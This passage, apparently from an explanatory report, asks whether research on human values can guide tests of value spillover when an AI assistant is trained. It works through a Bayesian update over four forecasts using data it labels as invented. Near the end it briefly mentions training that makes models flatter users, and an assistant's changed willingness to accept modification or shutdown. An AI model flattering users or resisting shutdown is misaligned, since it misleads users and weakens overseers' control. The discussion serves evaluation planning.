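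| No spillover | Training isolates the target value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before measuring anything, the developers might give each of the four forecasts a 25% chance. After each result, they multiply each forecast's probability by how likely the result would be if that forecast were correct, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%. The calculation below assumes that measurements scatter around a correct forecast with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the errors for different values are independent. The measurements are invented too.

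| Stage | Value circle | Rise in all values | Change of character | No spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before measuring | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After security: +0.07 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| After self-direction: −0.05 | 43% | 2% | 43% | 12% |
| After benevolence: −0.06 | 31% | Under 1% | 60% | 9% |

Three of the forecasts predict a rise in security, so observing one barely helps to distinguish between them. A team that tested only security might conclude that the circle model of values was correct without ruling out the other two. Measuring self-direction nearly rules out the forecast that all values rise, and only measuring benevolence distinguishes the circle model from a change of character.

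The priors still matter after three measurements. If the developers had trusted the human evidence more and started with 40% on the circle and 20% on each alternative, they would finish with 48% on the circle and 45% on the change of character. Running another experiment, such as one that varies the assistant's apparent motive, would be more useful than arguing about that difference.

The forecasts can also be partly true at once. With uncentred scores for all ten values, developers could estimate a general rise and a circular pattern together:

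change in a value = general rise + k × gain in conformity × cos(angle) + remainder

In the invented data, fitting the formula to security and self-direction gives a general rise of 0.01 and a k of about 0.37. With ten equal steps, the formula then predicts a change of +0.03 for benevolence. The measured change is −0.06, and neither the circle nor a general rise explains the difference of −0.09. Two values can't test the formula properly, because its two unknowns can always be set to fit them, but ten values could.

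### Choosing measurements and predicting sizes

Human findings are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how much it will change. As a checklist, they only need to point to plausible side effects, because testing for one that doesn't appear wastes only a few test runs. They give developers good reason to test values on every side of the circle, to include situations with and without forced choices, and to repeat the tests after further training.

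Predicting size requires much more, because the same score would have to mean the same amount of change in a person and a model. The panel studies and the Cardiff experiment don't supply a usable k even for people. Predicting duration requires that changes persist for similar reasons in both, but a model with fixed weights lacks some of those reasons, including lasting adaptation to new surroundings. An error about duration could also do more harm than wasting a test. A developer who expected self-direction to recover, as some migrants' values did, might release an assistant that stays less inventive until someone retrains it.

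The checklist also needs entries that don't come from research on human values. Training on almost any value can make a model flatter its users more, and steering can make it generally more obedient. Marks and colleagues list traits that matter for an assistant but have few precedents in human life or fiction, such as comfort with modification or shutdown and coordination with many copies of itself. Training an assistant to follow rules might make it more or less willing to let its developers switch it off, and the value circle has no position for that willingness.
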